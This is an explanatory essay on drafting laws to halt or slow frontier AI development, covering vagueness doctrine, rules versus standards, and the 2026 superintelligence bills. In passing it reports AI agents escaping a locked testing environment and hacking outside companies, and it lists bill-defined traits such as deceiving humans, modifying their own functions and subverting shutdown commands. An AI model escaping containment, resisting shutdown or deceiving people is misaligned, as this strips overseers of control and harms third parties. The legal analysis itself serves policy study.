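# Drafting a law to halt or slow AI development: vagueness, enforcement capacity and regulatory capture

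## What a law to halt or slow AI must specify

A law to halt or slow AI development forbids companies from building AI systems beyond a certain ability or size, or limits how fast they may build them. In 2026, legislators in the United States and Britain introduced several such bills, none of which has become law. Their sponsors fear superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human cognitive ability across most domains, because nobody knows how to keep such a system under control. Opponents fear losing the benefits of AI or losing the lead to China. Even people who share the sponsors' fear disagree about the drafting. A criminal law normally describes conduct that has already happened somewhere, but on most accounts nobody has yet built the systems these bills would ban.

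### How a frontier model comes about

Frontier models are AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached, and a frontier developer is a company that trains them. Training sets a model's weights, the billions or trillions of numbers that determine how it responds. A program feeds the model enormous quantities of text and other data, measures its errors, adjusts the weights to reduce them, and repeats. Further training on graded tasks turns the model into an assistant or an agent, a model that carries out multi-step work on a computer by itself. The developer's staff then test the model and use it inside the company. Customers may get it months later or not at all.

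A law that applies only at release does not cover internal use, which is easy to overlook. Much of what alarmed legislators in 2026 happened before any customer was involved. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Anthropic revealed in April that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos, had taught itself to find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed in common software for nearly two decades. In June the company disclosed that Claude was writing more than 80% of its internal code. In July OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped a locked testing environment and hacked into at least two outside companies.

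Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). For language models, a common estimate is six times the number of weights times the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data. A model with one trillion weights and 20 trillion tokens of data would need about 6 × 10¹² × 2 × 10¹³ = 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. A developer can work this out before training starts, but learns what the model can do only afterwards. Drafters therefore like to use training compute to set the threshold above which a law applies.

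Few organisations can afford computation on this scale for a single model, so an enforcer would at least know which companies to check. A bill in the Illinois General Assembly uses a compute cost above $100 million as one test of a frontier model. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) names Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta among the companies developing frontier models, along with some smaller start-ups.

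### Halt, pause, slowdown and safety requirement

People use "halt", "pause", "slowdown" and "safety requirement" loosely, but the differences matter in a statute. A halt forbids an activity indefinitely. A pause forbids it for a fixed time or until some condition holds. A slowdown lets the activity continue but limits its rate. A safety requirement lets a developer go as fast as it likes, provided it passes the tests or takes the precautions that the law demands.

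One bill can combine a permanent ban with a temporary pause. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would permanently ban superintelligence and pause other advanced AI development until a new federal regulator has rules and a review process in place, according to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders.

Conditions can also determine when a pause starts. In *Coordinated Pausing*, Alaga and Schuett proposed a scheme in which no developer pauses until a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities. That model's developer then stops certain research, and other developers do the same once they are notified.

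The case for a slowdown over a halt comes mostly from Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. He wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that "pacing does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Instead, companies would take enough time to make their models safe, and outside evaluators would confirm this. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing more measurably, as moderating when AIs above a specified capability level are created. An enforcer could check whether a company had kept to a set date more easily than whether it had taken enough time.

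The choice between halting and slowing AI reflects a disagreement about the technology. Amodei believes that developers can make very powerful AI safe with more time, and that a full stop would give authoritarian states the lead. Bernie Sanders, the Vermont senator behind the ban bill, wants to rule out any system that humanity cannot fully control. If an extra year or two is enough to achieve control, a halt gives up a great deal for little; otherwise, a slowdown only postpones the disaster.

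Labels can also mislead, since a "moratorium" may have no fixed end. Sanders's earlier bill, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), would stop the construction and upgrading of AI data centres until Congress enacts laws that, among other things, require federal review of AI products before release, share the economic gains with workers and keep data centres from raising electricity bills. One of those laws must also expressly end the moratorium, so the pause would continue indefinitely if Congress failed to act.

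A 2025 statement called for a prohibition on superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus on safety and "strong public buy-in". Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher, described the proposal as "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" but a requirement for adequate safety measures (Hardin, 2026, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*). His description is half right, because public buy-in is not a safety measure and a developer cannot obtain it by engineering. The signatories also did not name anyone to certify that either condition had been met.

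### The six parts of a prohibition

Whichever of these a legislature chooses, a prohibition has to settle six things: the object, the forbidden act, the mental state of the accused, the exceptions, the penalty and the enforcer. An invented ban can fit all six into one sentence:

> No person may knowingly develop superintelligent AI, except for approved safety research. Anyone who violates this rule faces up to ten years in prison. The Department of Commerce shall enforce it.

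It reads like a complete law, but a prosecutor would struggle to use it.

The invented sentence gives a court no way to choose between competing definitions of its object, "superintelligent AI". The press release that Hardin wrote defines superintelligence as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. Under a British bill, which Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* summarises, the test is instead whether a system can seriously damage national security by displacing or circumventing human authorities. A system that could seize control of a power grid and defeat every attempt to switch it off, but was mediocre at chemistry, law and most other things, might well meet the British test but not the press release's definition.

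A law that forbids developing a model must specify when development begins. It could begin with the design, on the first day of training, or only when the model crosses the legal threshold, by which time the model already exists. A ban on development does not cover someone who steals a finished model's weights, so a law meant to address theft must also forbid possession. Nor does it cover an investor who pays for the training, unless the law also forbids funding. If the law forbids only deployment, meaning putting a model to use, it must specify whether use by the developer's own staff counts. The draft text of ControlAI's British bill, the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, covers "development, deployment, and operation". Including "operation" makes it harder to argue that a model running only inside the company is exempt.

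The mental-state requirement, "knowingly", could mean only that the accused knew they were training a model, or it could mean they knew the model would turn out superintelligent. Under the second reading, nearly everyone could escape conviction because, as Alaga and Schuett note, new capabilities can emerge unintentionally and unpredictably as developers scale models up. A drafter might add recklessness, which means ignoring a serious risk that one is aware of. The Illinois bill uses roughly this standard for civil liability. It shields a developer that did not cause critical harm "intentionally or recklessly", if the developer also published a safety protocol and a transparency report. Removing the mental-state requirement altogether would make conviction easier, but it would also mean imprisoning people for accidents.

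The exception for "approved safety research" does not specify who approves the research, or on what grounds. It could also be very broad, because a developer could describe a good deal of frontier training as safety research. Amodei calls current models an almost endless "gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well. But omitting the exception could hinder safety research, because researchers may need powerful models to learn how to control them. The sentence also does not mention the armed forces and intelligence agencies, which would presumably ask for their own exception.

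The invented sentence sets a penalty of ten years in prison, which may frighten an individual engineer, but it does not specify which of a company's thousands of employees "developed" the model, or what happens to the company. Sanders and his co-sponsor, Representative Greg Casar of Texas, propose up to 20 years for individuals and what they call the "corporate death penalty" for firms. Punishment also comes after the fact, and if the sponsors are right about the danger, a conviction two years later is of little use. The law therefore needs a power to stop the training and destroy the model, which the invented sentence does not provide.

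Naming the Department of Commerce as the enforcer does not give it inspectors, access to data centres or the skill to judge a model. The sentence does not define superintelligence, so the department would in practice decide what counts as a crime, at least until a court disagreed.

Real bills also have gaps of this sort. The data centre bill precisely defines some of the sites it covers, namely those that exceed 20 megawatts and have either very power-dense server racks or liquid cooling. But it also covers any site "used for the development or operation of artificial intelligence models at scale" and puts no number on "at scale", so a site below the exact thresholds could still be covered. The bill bans building or upgrading covered sites, which, read literally, would stop an operator from upgrading a fire-suppression system. The Secretary of Energy may issue subpoenas, demand written answers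 and inspect sites. The bill has no mental-state requirement, no exceptions, and no fine or prison term. The closest it comes to a penalty is letting the Secretary make future permits depend on compliance.

### How the question reached legislatures

In March 2023 more than 1,100 people, including Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, signed an open letter asking all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Work on existing systems could continue. The letter called for a "verifiable" pause but, as Fortune (2023) observed, did not explain how verification would work. If companies would not agree, governments were to impose a moratorium. The companies did not pause, and no government imposed a moratorium. Amodei has since argued that a pause made little sense in 2023 because the models available then were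 too weak for anyone to learn much from them about the risks of stronger ones.

The next large appeal dropped the fixed period. On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that campaigns on AI risk, released the statement that Russell defended. Almost 65,000 people signed it, from the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio to the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck. Sanders quoted both appeals in the findings of the data centre bill he introduced in March 2026.

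On 28 July 2026, employees of AI companies published a letter titled "Pacing the Frontier". SiliconANGLE counted 1,134 signatories at launch, and a day later Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, put the number above 1,200. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools that would make a slowdown possible, but did not ask for a slowdown itself. The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, quotes their reasoning that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools" to set a common pace. More than three years after the 2023 letter, people inside the industry still saw no adequate way to coordinate a slowdown.

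Sanders and Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September and unveiled it on the 23rd. On the 8th, the Labour MP Alex Sobel presented the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, which the campaign group ControlAI had drafted, to the British Parliament. Amodei published his call for pacing on the 12th, a few days after a researcher left Anthropic accusing the industry of "gambling with our lives". The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown* reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Musk, who owns the developer xAI, quickly agreed. Amodei proposed stationing evaluators inside each company, then having companies in democratic countries agree on limits with government help, then making an international arrangement. In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlined legislation that included speed limits on recursive self-improvement,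 in which AI designs and builds better AI, which then does the same.

Governments were less supportive. President Donald Trump dismissed the efforts to limit AI as a "conspiracy", ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) reported, and the ban bill was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reported that British ministers would not support Sobel's bill but left room for narrower measures on national security.

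### Precision against discretion

A drafter could repair much of the invented sentence by replacing "superintelligent AI" with "any model trained with more than 10²⁷ FLOP". Developers and courts could then tell which models the law covers. But developers could stay within the law by training with 9.9 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or by finding a method that gets the same ability from less computation. Technical change can also make a fixed definition obsolete when nobody is trying to evade it. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, warned that the definitions of AI in many state and federal proposals may not capture future models.

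Looser wording closes those loopholes, but somebody then has to decide what it covers. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has traits that their bill would forbid. If so, the ban's reach in practice would depend on whom the enforcer chose to pursue. The enforcer could spare a favoured company, burden its rival, or threaten a developer over something unrelated to safety.

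The companies have good reason to want a say in such decisions. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asked whether the industry should be permitted to police itself, and pointed out that Amodei's firm was winning the race he proposed to slow, was preparing to sell shares to the public, and was boasting of a $30 trillion market. This shows why wording matters for regulatory capture, which means steering a law or its enforcer away from the public interest and towards an interest it should restrain. It doesn't show that Amodei is insincere or that the proposal is bad. A company can lobby over a number when Congress chooses or reopens it, but it can lobby over an official's judgement every time the official has to make one.

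## Vague, too broad or too narrow: three defects and how courts treat them

A ban on AI can fail because people can't tell what it forbids, or because it forbids too much or too little. These defects need different repairs, and fixing one can make another worse. American courts strike down laws for vagueness much more readily than for covering too much or too little.

### Telling the defects apart

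A law is vague when its wording does not tell people what it forbids, or leaves enforcers free to decide what it forbids. It is too broad when it forbids conduct its drafters did not mean to cover, and too narrow when it leaves out conduct as dangerous as what it forbids.

"No one may train a dangerously capable model" is vague because developers could not predict which models it would cover. It need not be too broad or too narrow, since a wise enforcer might apply it to exactly the right models. "No one may train a neural network with more than one million weights" is clear but far too broad, since it would outlaw software that reads medical scans. The central ban in Sanders's earlier bill is clear but too narrow. According to *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026), it prohibits the construction of new AI data centres, so a company could go on training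 dangerous models in the data centres it already has.

One clause can be both vague and too broad. The American ban on superintelligence also covers traits that "could lead to" it, as Reason points out. The phrase leaves unclear how likely that outcome must be, and on a natural reading it covers models already in use.

Lawyers confuse vagueness with breadth too. In the Supreme Court case *Hoffman Estates v. Flipside, Hoffman Estates* (1982), a shop challenged a village ordinance on drug paraphernalia as "overbroad" because it might cover items with innocent uses. Justice Marshall used corncob pipes to separate the two complaints. If a court read the ordinance as banning the sale of every kind of pipe, a seller of corncob pipes could not call it unclear and could only object that the village had never meant to cover them.

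The objection that a law is too broad seldom succeeds as a constitutional argument in an American court. A business has little protection against a regulation that covers harmless products along with harmful ones, unless the regulation is irrational or restricts a right such as free speech. The objection that a law is too narrow is usually even less successful, because a legislature may address only part of a problem. If an AI ban has either defect, Congress will probably have to fix it.

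### The settled core and the disputed edge

In a 1957 lecture, the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart imagined a rule forbidding vehicles in a public park. The rule plainly covers a car, but Hart asked whether it also covers bicycles, roller skates, toy cars and aeroplanes. He argued that a general word has a core of settled meaning and a "penumbra of debatable cases" around it. Schauer (2008), in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, explains that Hart was answering the legal realists, who thought legal rules highly indeterminate. Hart believed they had studied too many difficult appeals and too few of the easy cases that never reach a court. One puzzling case under an AI bill therefore proves little, because any bill will have some.

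"Develop" clearly covers a company that designs a model, collects the data and runs the training. It is less clear whether the word covers a start-up that gives further training to somebody else's published model, a programmer who connects an existing model to tools that let it work unattended for weeks, or a professor who publishes a better training method. A court would not have to decide those cases to convict the company that did the original training.

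"Superintelligence" is harder to apply because, unlike a car, it is something most people would say nobody has seen. A system that outdid every human at every mental task would clearly qualify, but the ban would already have failed by the time a court saw one. Prosecutions early enough to help would involve borderline systems.

On the day Sanders announced the ban, OpenAI released a model called Astra. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said it could be powerful enough to qualify as artificial general intelligence, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). That term usually means AI that can do most mental work about as well as people can. The sponsors' summary, Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, includes systems that "match or exceed" human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks". Had the ban been in force,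 a prosecutor could have quoted Brockman's remark in court. OpenAI could have replied that Astra still did badly in some domains, and the summary doesn't specify in how many domains a system must match or exceed human performance.

The Harvard legal theorist Lon Fuller thought Hart put too much weight on single words. In *Positivism and Fidelity to Law*, Fuller (1958) imagined local patriots mounting a working Second World War truck on a pedestal in the park as a memorial. The truck is a vehicle, but Fuller argued that nobody could tell whether Hart's rule against vehicles in the park covered it without asking what the rule was for. An AI ban would produce similar cases. A police laboratory that kept a forbidden model's weights as evidence would "possess" the model, but no sensible judge would convict it.

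Using a law's purpose to convict is riskier. Fuller also imagined a five-dollar fine for sleeping in a railway station. One man dozes upright while waiting for a delayed train at 3 a.m. Another has settled down with a blanket and pillow, but the police arrest him before he falls asleep. Fuller suggested that a judge could fine the second man and release the first while remaining faithful to the law. By the same reasoning, a judge could convict a company of "developing" superintelligence after it had bought the chips and announced its plan, but before it had started training.

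American courts are wary of going that far beyond a law's words in prosecutions. Schauer thinks Hart almost certainly took the vehicle example from *McBoyle v. United States* (1931), which concerned a law against moving stolen vehicles across state lines. The Supreme Court held that the law did not cover an aeroplane, because its wording suggested things that travel on land, and people deserve fair warning, in ordinary language, of what counts as a crime.

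### The American test for vagueness

Under the void-for-vagueness doctrine, the Constitution requires laws to give fair warning. The doctrine rests on the rule that the government may not take anyone's life, liberty or property without due process of law. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Void-for-Vagueness Doctrine in Criminal Law* (2025), a criminal law can violate due process if ordinary people cannot understand what it forbids, or if it gives enforcers so little guidance that it encourages arbitrary enforcement.

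*Connally v. General Construction Co.* (1926) is an early example of the first failure. Oklahoma required contractors on public works to pay at least the "current rate" of wages in the locality, and the Supreme Court struck down the law because employers could not tell which rate or how large a locality the law meant. In *Grayned v. City of Rockford* (1972), the Court explained why both failures matter: vague laws can trap innocent people and leave basic policy decisions to police officers, judges and juries.

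By 1983 the Supreme Court considered arbitrary enforcement the more important concern. In *Kolender v. Lawson*, it struck down a California law that required people loitering or wandering on the streets to show the police "credible and reliable" identification, because an officer could decide on the spot whether somebody's papers were good enough. The Congressional Research Service suggests that the law might have survived if it had listed acceptable documents. The equivalent fix in an AI law would be to name the tests a model must take and the scores that would make it illegal.

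In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down part of a law that imposed at least 15 years in prison for illegal gun possession on anyone with three earlier convictions for a "violent felony". The clause at issue covered any crime involving "a serious potential risk of physical injury". Judges had to estimate the danger of the ordinary version of the crime, rather than of what the offender had actually done, without knowing how much danger was enough. For burglary, they had to decide whether an ordinary burglar enters an occupied home by night or an empty one by day. The Court had already tried four times since 2007 to make sense of the clause. It added that a few obvious cases do not save a vague law. In 1921 it had voided a ban on "unjust or unreasonable" grocery prices, although a thousand dollars for a pound of sugar would plainly have been unreasonable.

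A ban on AI that "could lead to" superintelligence also leaves unclear both how to estimate the danger and how much danger is too much. The government could reasonably reply that the Court said it did not generally doubt laws that apply terms such as "substantial risk" to real conduct, and that a court could examine the actual model and experts could test it. But this reply is stronger for what a model can already do than for what it might lead to, which a judge would again have to imagine.

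A developer could challenge the ban before anyone enforced it, but would probably lose unless the wording was hopelessly vague. Courts presume that an Act of Congress is valid, try to read unclear laws narrowly, and usually judge vagueness on the facts of the case before them. Someone whose conduct clearly breaks a law generally cannot challenge it for being unclear when applied to others, though *Johnson* left the limits of that principle unsettled. The Supreme Court has also said that people who deliberately go close to the line take the risk of crossing it, and a company trying to build the most capable model still allowed would be taking that risk.

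All of these predictions are uncertain. The legal scholar Johnson (2023) argues that the official test "hardly explains" the outcomes of the Court's vagueness cases.

### Why prison, business and intent change the test

The ordinance in *Hoffman Estates* required a $150 licence to sell anything "designed or marketed for use with illegal cannabis or drugs". The Supreme Court upheld it, explaining that economic regulation faces a looser vagueness test. Businesses have to plan carefully, so they can be expected to read the regulations first, and they can often ask the regulator what a phrase means. Criminal laws face a stricter test because the consequences of a mistake are more severe. The test is stricter still if a law threatens free speech.

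Rice, in *Reforming Variable Vagueness*, calls these categories blunt, and an AI ban would fit several with opposite effects. The ban would regulate a few wealthy companies that employ many lawyers, which favours the government, but the long prison terms that Sanders and Casar propose favour the defendants.

Replacing prison with civil penalties might help less than a drafter hopes. Marshall thought even the village's nominally civil ordinance might need a fairly strict test, because it stigmatised the shops it covered. In *Sessions v. Dimaya* (2018), the government argued for a looser test for deportation laws because deportation is civil. The Congressional Research Service (2018) reports that the Court rejected this argument and struck down a clause much like the one in *Johnson*, by five votes to four. According to the Federalist Society, four of the five relied largely on the severity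 of deportation, while Justice Gorsuch would also have applied a strict test to other civil laws. A court might well consider the forced dissolution of a company severe enough to require a strict test too.

Courts apply the vagueness test less strictly when a law requires proof of a mental state. People who know their conduct is illegal cannot claim they had no warning, and a prosecutor who has to prove knowledge has less freedom to choose targets. In *Hoffman Estates*, the Court found "marketed for use" clearer than "designed for use" because a shop can hardly market something for a purpose without intending it. The shop, Flipside, had displayed *Marijuana Grower's Guide* close to its pipes.

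### Banning by resemblance: the Analogue Act

Chemists can alter an illegal drug slightly and sell the new one before the government bans it. Congress responded with the Controlled Substance Analogue Enforcement Act of 1986. Fixed definitions of AI invite the same kind of evasion.

Controlled drugs ordinarily appear on lists that officials update through public rule-making, according to the question presented in the Supreme Court case *McFadden v. United States* (2015). The Analogue Act also covers unlisted substances if they are intended for human consumption. The Court assumed in that case that an unlisted substance must pass two tests to be covered. Its chemical structure must be "substantially similar" to that of a drug on one of the two strictest lists. It must also have a substantially similar or greater effect on the nervous system, or the seller must claim or intend that it does.

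Stephen McFadden supplied white powders with names such as "No Speed" and "The New Up" to a video store in Charlottesville, Virginia. He compared them to cocaine and crystal meth, but often labelled them "not for human consumption". The trial judge told the jurors they could convict if McFadden had knowingly distributed a substance with effects like those of a controlled drug and had intended people to consume it.

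The Supreme Court ruled that this was not enough. The government had to prove that McFadden knew the powder was a controlled substance. It could show either that he knew drug law controlled the powder, even if he didn't know what it was, or that he knew the features that made it an analogue, even if he had never heard of the Act. The Court sent the case back for the appeals court to decide whether the faulty instruction had mattered.

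Chief Justice Roberts agreed with the result but doubted that knowing what a drug is always proves knowledge that it is controlled. He asked readers which of two cough suppressants, dextromethorphan and hydrocodone, is a controlled substance, and gave the answer, hydrocodone, in a footnote.

McFadden also argued that the Act would be unconstitutionally vague unless the Court adopted an even stricter knowledge requirement. The appeals court had already rejected his complaint about lack of notice (Justia, *United States v. McFadden*, 2014). The Supreme Court replied that a mental-state requirement itself reduces vagueness. It did not rule directly on whether the Act was too vague, but the decision suggests that Congress can ban things because they resemble something already banned, if the accused must know what they are dealing with.

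A ban on systems "substantially similar to superintelligence" could use this approach. If a company kept running a model after its own tests showed that the model had the forbidden abilities, prosecutors could use the results to prove knowledge. But companies might then stop testing. McFadden's own lawyers accepted that a jury could convict someone who "deliberately avoided knowledge" of a drug's characteristics. An AI law would need similar wording or a duty to test.

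Even in drug law, courts have struggled to apply a similarity test. The National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers' brief in *McFadden v. United States* (2015) complained that appeals courts used markedly different tests for structural similarity, partly because scientists had not agreed on one. The Congressional Research Service describes a case in which a court held the "substantially similar" wording too vague to apply because there was no scientific consensus on whether the substance was chemically analogous to a controlled one. AI experts disagree about superintelligence at least as much, and a defendant could easily find some to testify.

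The comparison with drugs also fails in other ways. A laboratory can compare a suspicious powder with a sample of methcathinone, but no superintelligence exists to compare a new AI system with. A drafter could instead use a named existing model for comparison, but that would ban progress beyond that model, which is a different and much broader policy. Structure also reveals less about AI than about drugs, because a harmless chatbot and a dangerous agent can have nearly the same architecture and differ mainly in size and training. Finally, a drug seller usually sets out to copy a known effect, while an AI developer may commit the offence before finding out what the model can do.

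### Who pays for precision, and when

Lawyers call a law a rule if it settles what is forbidden before people act, and a standard if it leaves a judge or official to settle the details afterwards. A speed limit of 60 miles an hour is a rule, and a duty to drive at a reasonable speed is a standard. In *Rules Versus Standards*, Kaplow (1992) compared their costs. Rules usually cost more to create because somebody has to work out the answers in advance. Standards cost more to use because people who want to obey have to predict what a court will decide, and the court then has to decide it.

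The better choice therefore depends partly on how often people will use the law. Suppose, with invented figures, that a precise AI rule costs an agency $40 million more to write than a standard, and that each decision under the standard costs developers and courts an extra $2 million in lawyers, experts and delay. The rule pays for itself after 20 decisions. There are few frontier developers, but each makes many decisions about training and upgrading models, so they may reach 20 quickly. But if new technology makes the rule obsolete after five decisions, the agency will have spent an extra $40 million to save developers and courts $10 million.

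Rules and standards also burden different people. The public pays for most of the work of writing a rule, before anyone has broken it. Under a standard, developers pay for legal advice, and the first defendant may go to prison in the case that clarifies the law for everyone else.

Kaplow also found that people are more likely to follow the law when they can cheaply learn what it requires. For a ban on superintelligence, this seems a stronger argument for rules than the money saved on lawyers, because the ban's sponsors want to prevent the first accident, while courts can refine an ordinary standard over decades of accidents and lawsuits.

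A rule does not have to be simple. Kaplow treats a law's complexity separately from the choice between a rule and a standard. A limit on training compute with no exceptions would be too broad if it stopped a huge model that only forecast the weather, and too narrow if it missed a small model that was good at hacking. A longer rule could exempt the first and add a test for the second, but it would take more work to write and give companies more exceptions to exploit. Congress could also enact a standard and let an agency fill in the details, though how much power it may hand over is a separate question.

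### Whether code is speech

If an AI ban restricts speech, it faces a stricter vagueness test and possibly a separate challenge called overbreadth, which in American law is more specific than "too broad". Overbreadth lets a defendant challenge a law for restricting a substantial amount of other people's protected speech, even if the defendant's own conduct is unprotected. Judges worry that people will otherwise stay silent to be safe, or "steer far wider of the unlawful zone", a phrase quoted in MTSU's account of vague laws.

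The claim that code is speech owes much to Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student who wanted to publish an encryption program in the 1990s. The US government classed the program as a munition and demanded an export licence. In 1999 a federal appeals panel held that source code can be expression, because programmers use it to explain ideas to one another. It also held that the licensing scheme was an unconstitutional restraint on publication. The appeals court then withdrew the opinion so that more judges could rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules before they did. *Bernstein* is influential, but it isn't binding because the opinion was withdrawn.

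Other courts have accepted that code can be speech while letting the government regulate what it does. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), another appeals court upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs, because the order targeted the program's function. A ban on training would be even easier to defend, because people don't read a model's billions of weights to learn what a programmer thinks, and a training run inside a data centre communicates nothing to the public.

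The objection is much stronger against a law that stops researchers from publishing training methods or source code. A drafter could avoid most of the problem by regulating only the training and running of models. The law might then be too narrow, since somebody could legally publish instructions for building the forbidden system.

### Legal certainty in Britain and the European Union

British courts cannot strike down an Act of Parliament, so a vague version of Sobel's bill, if passed, would remain law. Judges could read it narrowly. They could also declare it incompatible with the European Convention on Human Rights, which forbids punishment without a sufficiently clear law, but Parliament would decide whether to change the Act. The EU's Court of Justice can annul EU legislation that violates the principle of legal certainty, which requires rules to be clear and their effects foreseeable.

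European judges tolerate a good deal of loose wording, especially when the accused is a professional who can take legal advice. In *Cantoni v. France* (1996), a supermarket manager convicted of illegally selling medicines complained that the legal definition of a medicine was too unclear. The European Court of Human Rights disagreed because a manager who took proper advice should have seen the risk of prosecution. A frontier AI developer would struggle to show that it deserved more warning than the manager did.

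## Banning a capability: the superintelligence bills

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S. 5493) would outlaw AI systems mainly for what they can do. It would permanently ban superintelligence and ban any system with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", a trait that could lead to superintelligence. It would also temporarily pause advanced AI, based on how much computation was used to train a system rather than on its abilities. The precursor ban would probably affect companies first.

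### Two definitions of superintelligence

According to Stan's (2026) paraphrase of the bill in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, a system is superintelligent if it beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or if it could plan and carry out humanity's destruction or disempowerment.

The sponsors seem to have narrowed the intelligence definition shortly before introducing the bill. Sanders and Casar's 3 September summary covered systems that "match or exceed" human performance across "a broad range" of domains. Three weeks later, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) reported a definition that covers only systems exceeding human ability. A system as good as a competent accountant, programmer and translator might have met the summary's wording, but it would not meet the newer definition. Brockman's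 remark that Astra might be artificial general intelligence would also be less useful to a prosecutor, since artificial general intelligence need only equal human ability.

As reported, the definition still leaves open which people a system must beat. Suppose a court had a list of 100 cognitive tasks, and a model beat the average adult at 80 of them, the average professional at 55 and the world's best person at 10. The model would count as superintelligent compared with the average adult or professional, but not compared with the world's best. Lawyers would also argue over the list. Whether a model that was excellent at mathematics but very bad at running a business counted as superintelligent could depend on whether the list had one entry for mathematics or twenty.

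The takeover definition avoids counting tasks and is closer to what the sponsors fear. But whether a system could disempower humanity depends partly on humanity's defences. A model might be able to shut down every power grid in January but not in June, after the operators had repaired the flaws it would have used. The same model would then no longer legally count as superintelligent. The definition also doesn't settle whether a prosecutor may count many copies of a model together, which matters because a hundred thousand copies working together might threaten a government even if a single copy would not.

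The September summary gave "overthrowing or undermining the U.S. government" as an example of disempowering humanity. A court could read "undermining" to cover a cheap program that floods social media with lies about an election. The sponsors surely did not mean that, and the introduced bill, as reported, refers only to humanity.

### "Can easily be modified to exhibit"

The same summary covered a system that "exhibits or can easily be modified to exhibit" the forbidden abilities. Without such wording, a developer could train a superintelligent model, add a filter that makes it refuse dangerous requests, and argue that the finished product lacks the forbidden abilities.

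The phrase matters most for a weak model that becomes strong with added tools. A model that only answers questions may be bad at hacking. It may become good at hacking, without any change to its weights, if an engineer puts it inside a program, called a scaffold, that lets it run code, read the results, keep notes and try again thousands of times. If the law covered only abilities that a system already exhibits, the model's developer could say it had built the harmless part, and only the engineer would be guilty. Under the longer wording, the developer is also responsible for what other people could easily do with the model.

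"Easily" needs a measure, though. Adding the forbidden ability is plainly easy if a hobbyist can do it with $500 of extra training, and plainly hard if it takes $500 million, but a $5 million modification is easy for Google and out of reach for most universities. Ease also changes over time. Once somebody publishes a good scaffold for free, every existing copy of a model may become easy to modify, and a company that had complied with the law could then be breaking it. A drafter could reduce both problems by setting a maximum cost, perhaps as a share of the original training cost, and by specifying the date as of which a court must judge ease.

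### The precursor characteristics

Del Schlangen, who analysed the bill for Reason, reports that it defines a precursor as any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence and then lists six. Two of these are the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development and the ability to circumvent restrictions to hack into computers. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) names three more: the capacity to "uplift" the design of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify the system's own functions. The sixth may be resistance to being switched off, because a statement from Sanders's office, quoted in Gizmodo's *Bernie Sanders Calls for Global Ban on AI ‘Superintelligence’*, gives "subverting shutdown commands" as an example of the dangerous abilities the bill would outlaw.

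Only some of these traits are plausible steps towards superintelligence. AI that automates AI research could help build a smarter successor, so "could lead to" fits it well. A model that helps someone make a nerve agent is dangerous whether or not it leads to anything smarter. Deception and resistance to shutdown are a separate concern because they make a system harder to control.

The mismatch allows two readings. If the list is conclusive, any system with a listed trait is illegal, whether or not it could lead to superintelligence. That would include a poker program that bluffs, because it deceives humans. If the government must also show that the particular system's trait could lead to superintelligence, the poker program is legal. But prosecutors would then have to prove that a system could lead to something nobody has built, which involves much the same guesswork that led the Supreme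 Court to strike down the "violent felony" clause in *Johnson*.

A court would probably find a way to spare the poker program. In *Bond v. United States* (2014), prosecutors had used a law implementing the international ban on chemical weapons against a woman who spread irritating chemicals on a romantic rival's door knob, car door and mailbox, causing a minor burn on the rival's thumb. The law's definition of a chemical weapon was broad enough to cover this, but the Supreme Court refused to apply it to an ordinary local assault without a clearer sign that Congress intended it. A frontier developer could expect much less help from *Bond*, because Sanders and Casar have frontier models in mind.

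### Forbidden acts, recklessness and penalties

According to Reason, the bill bars anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system that displays even one of the traits, and this includes deployment inside the company. It therefore covers internal use, stolen weights and investors, which the hypothetical ban did not.

The same verbs cover people the sponsors probably don't object to. Anyone who has downloaded an open-weight model, one whose developer has published the weights, possesses it. A pension fund that buys newly issued shares in an AI company is arguably funding its models. A laboratory has to possess or run models to test them for dangerous traits. The law would need exceptions for at least some of these people, and each exception would need its own limits.

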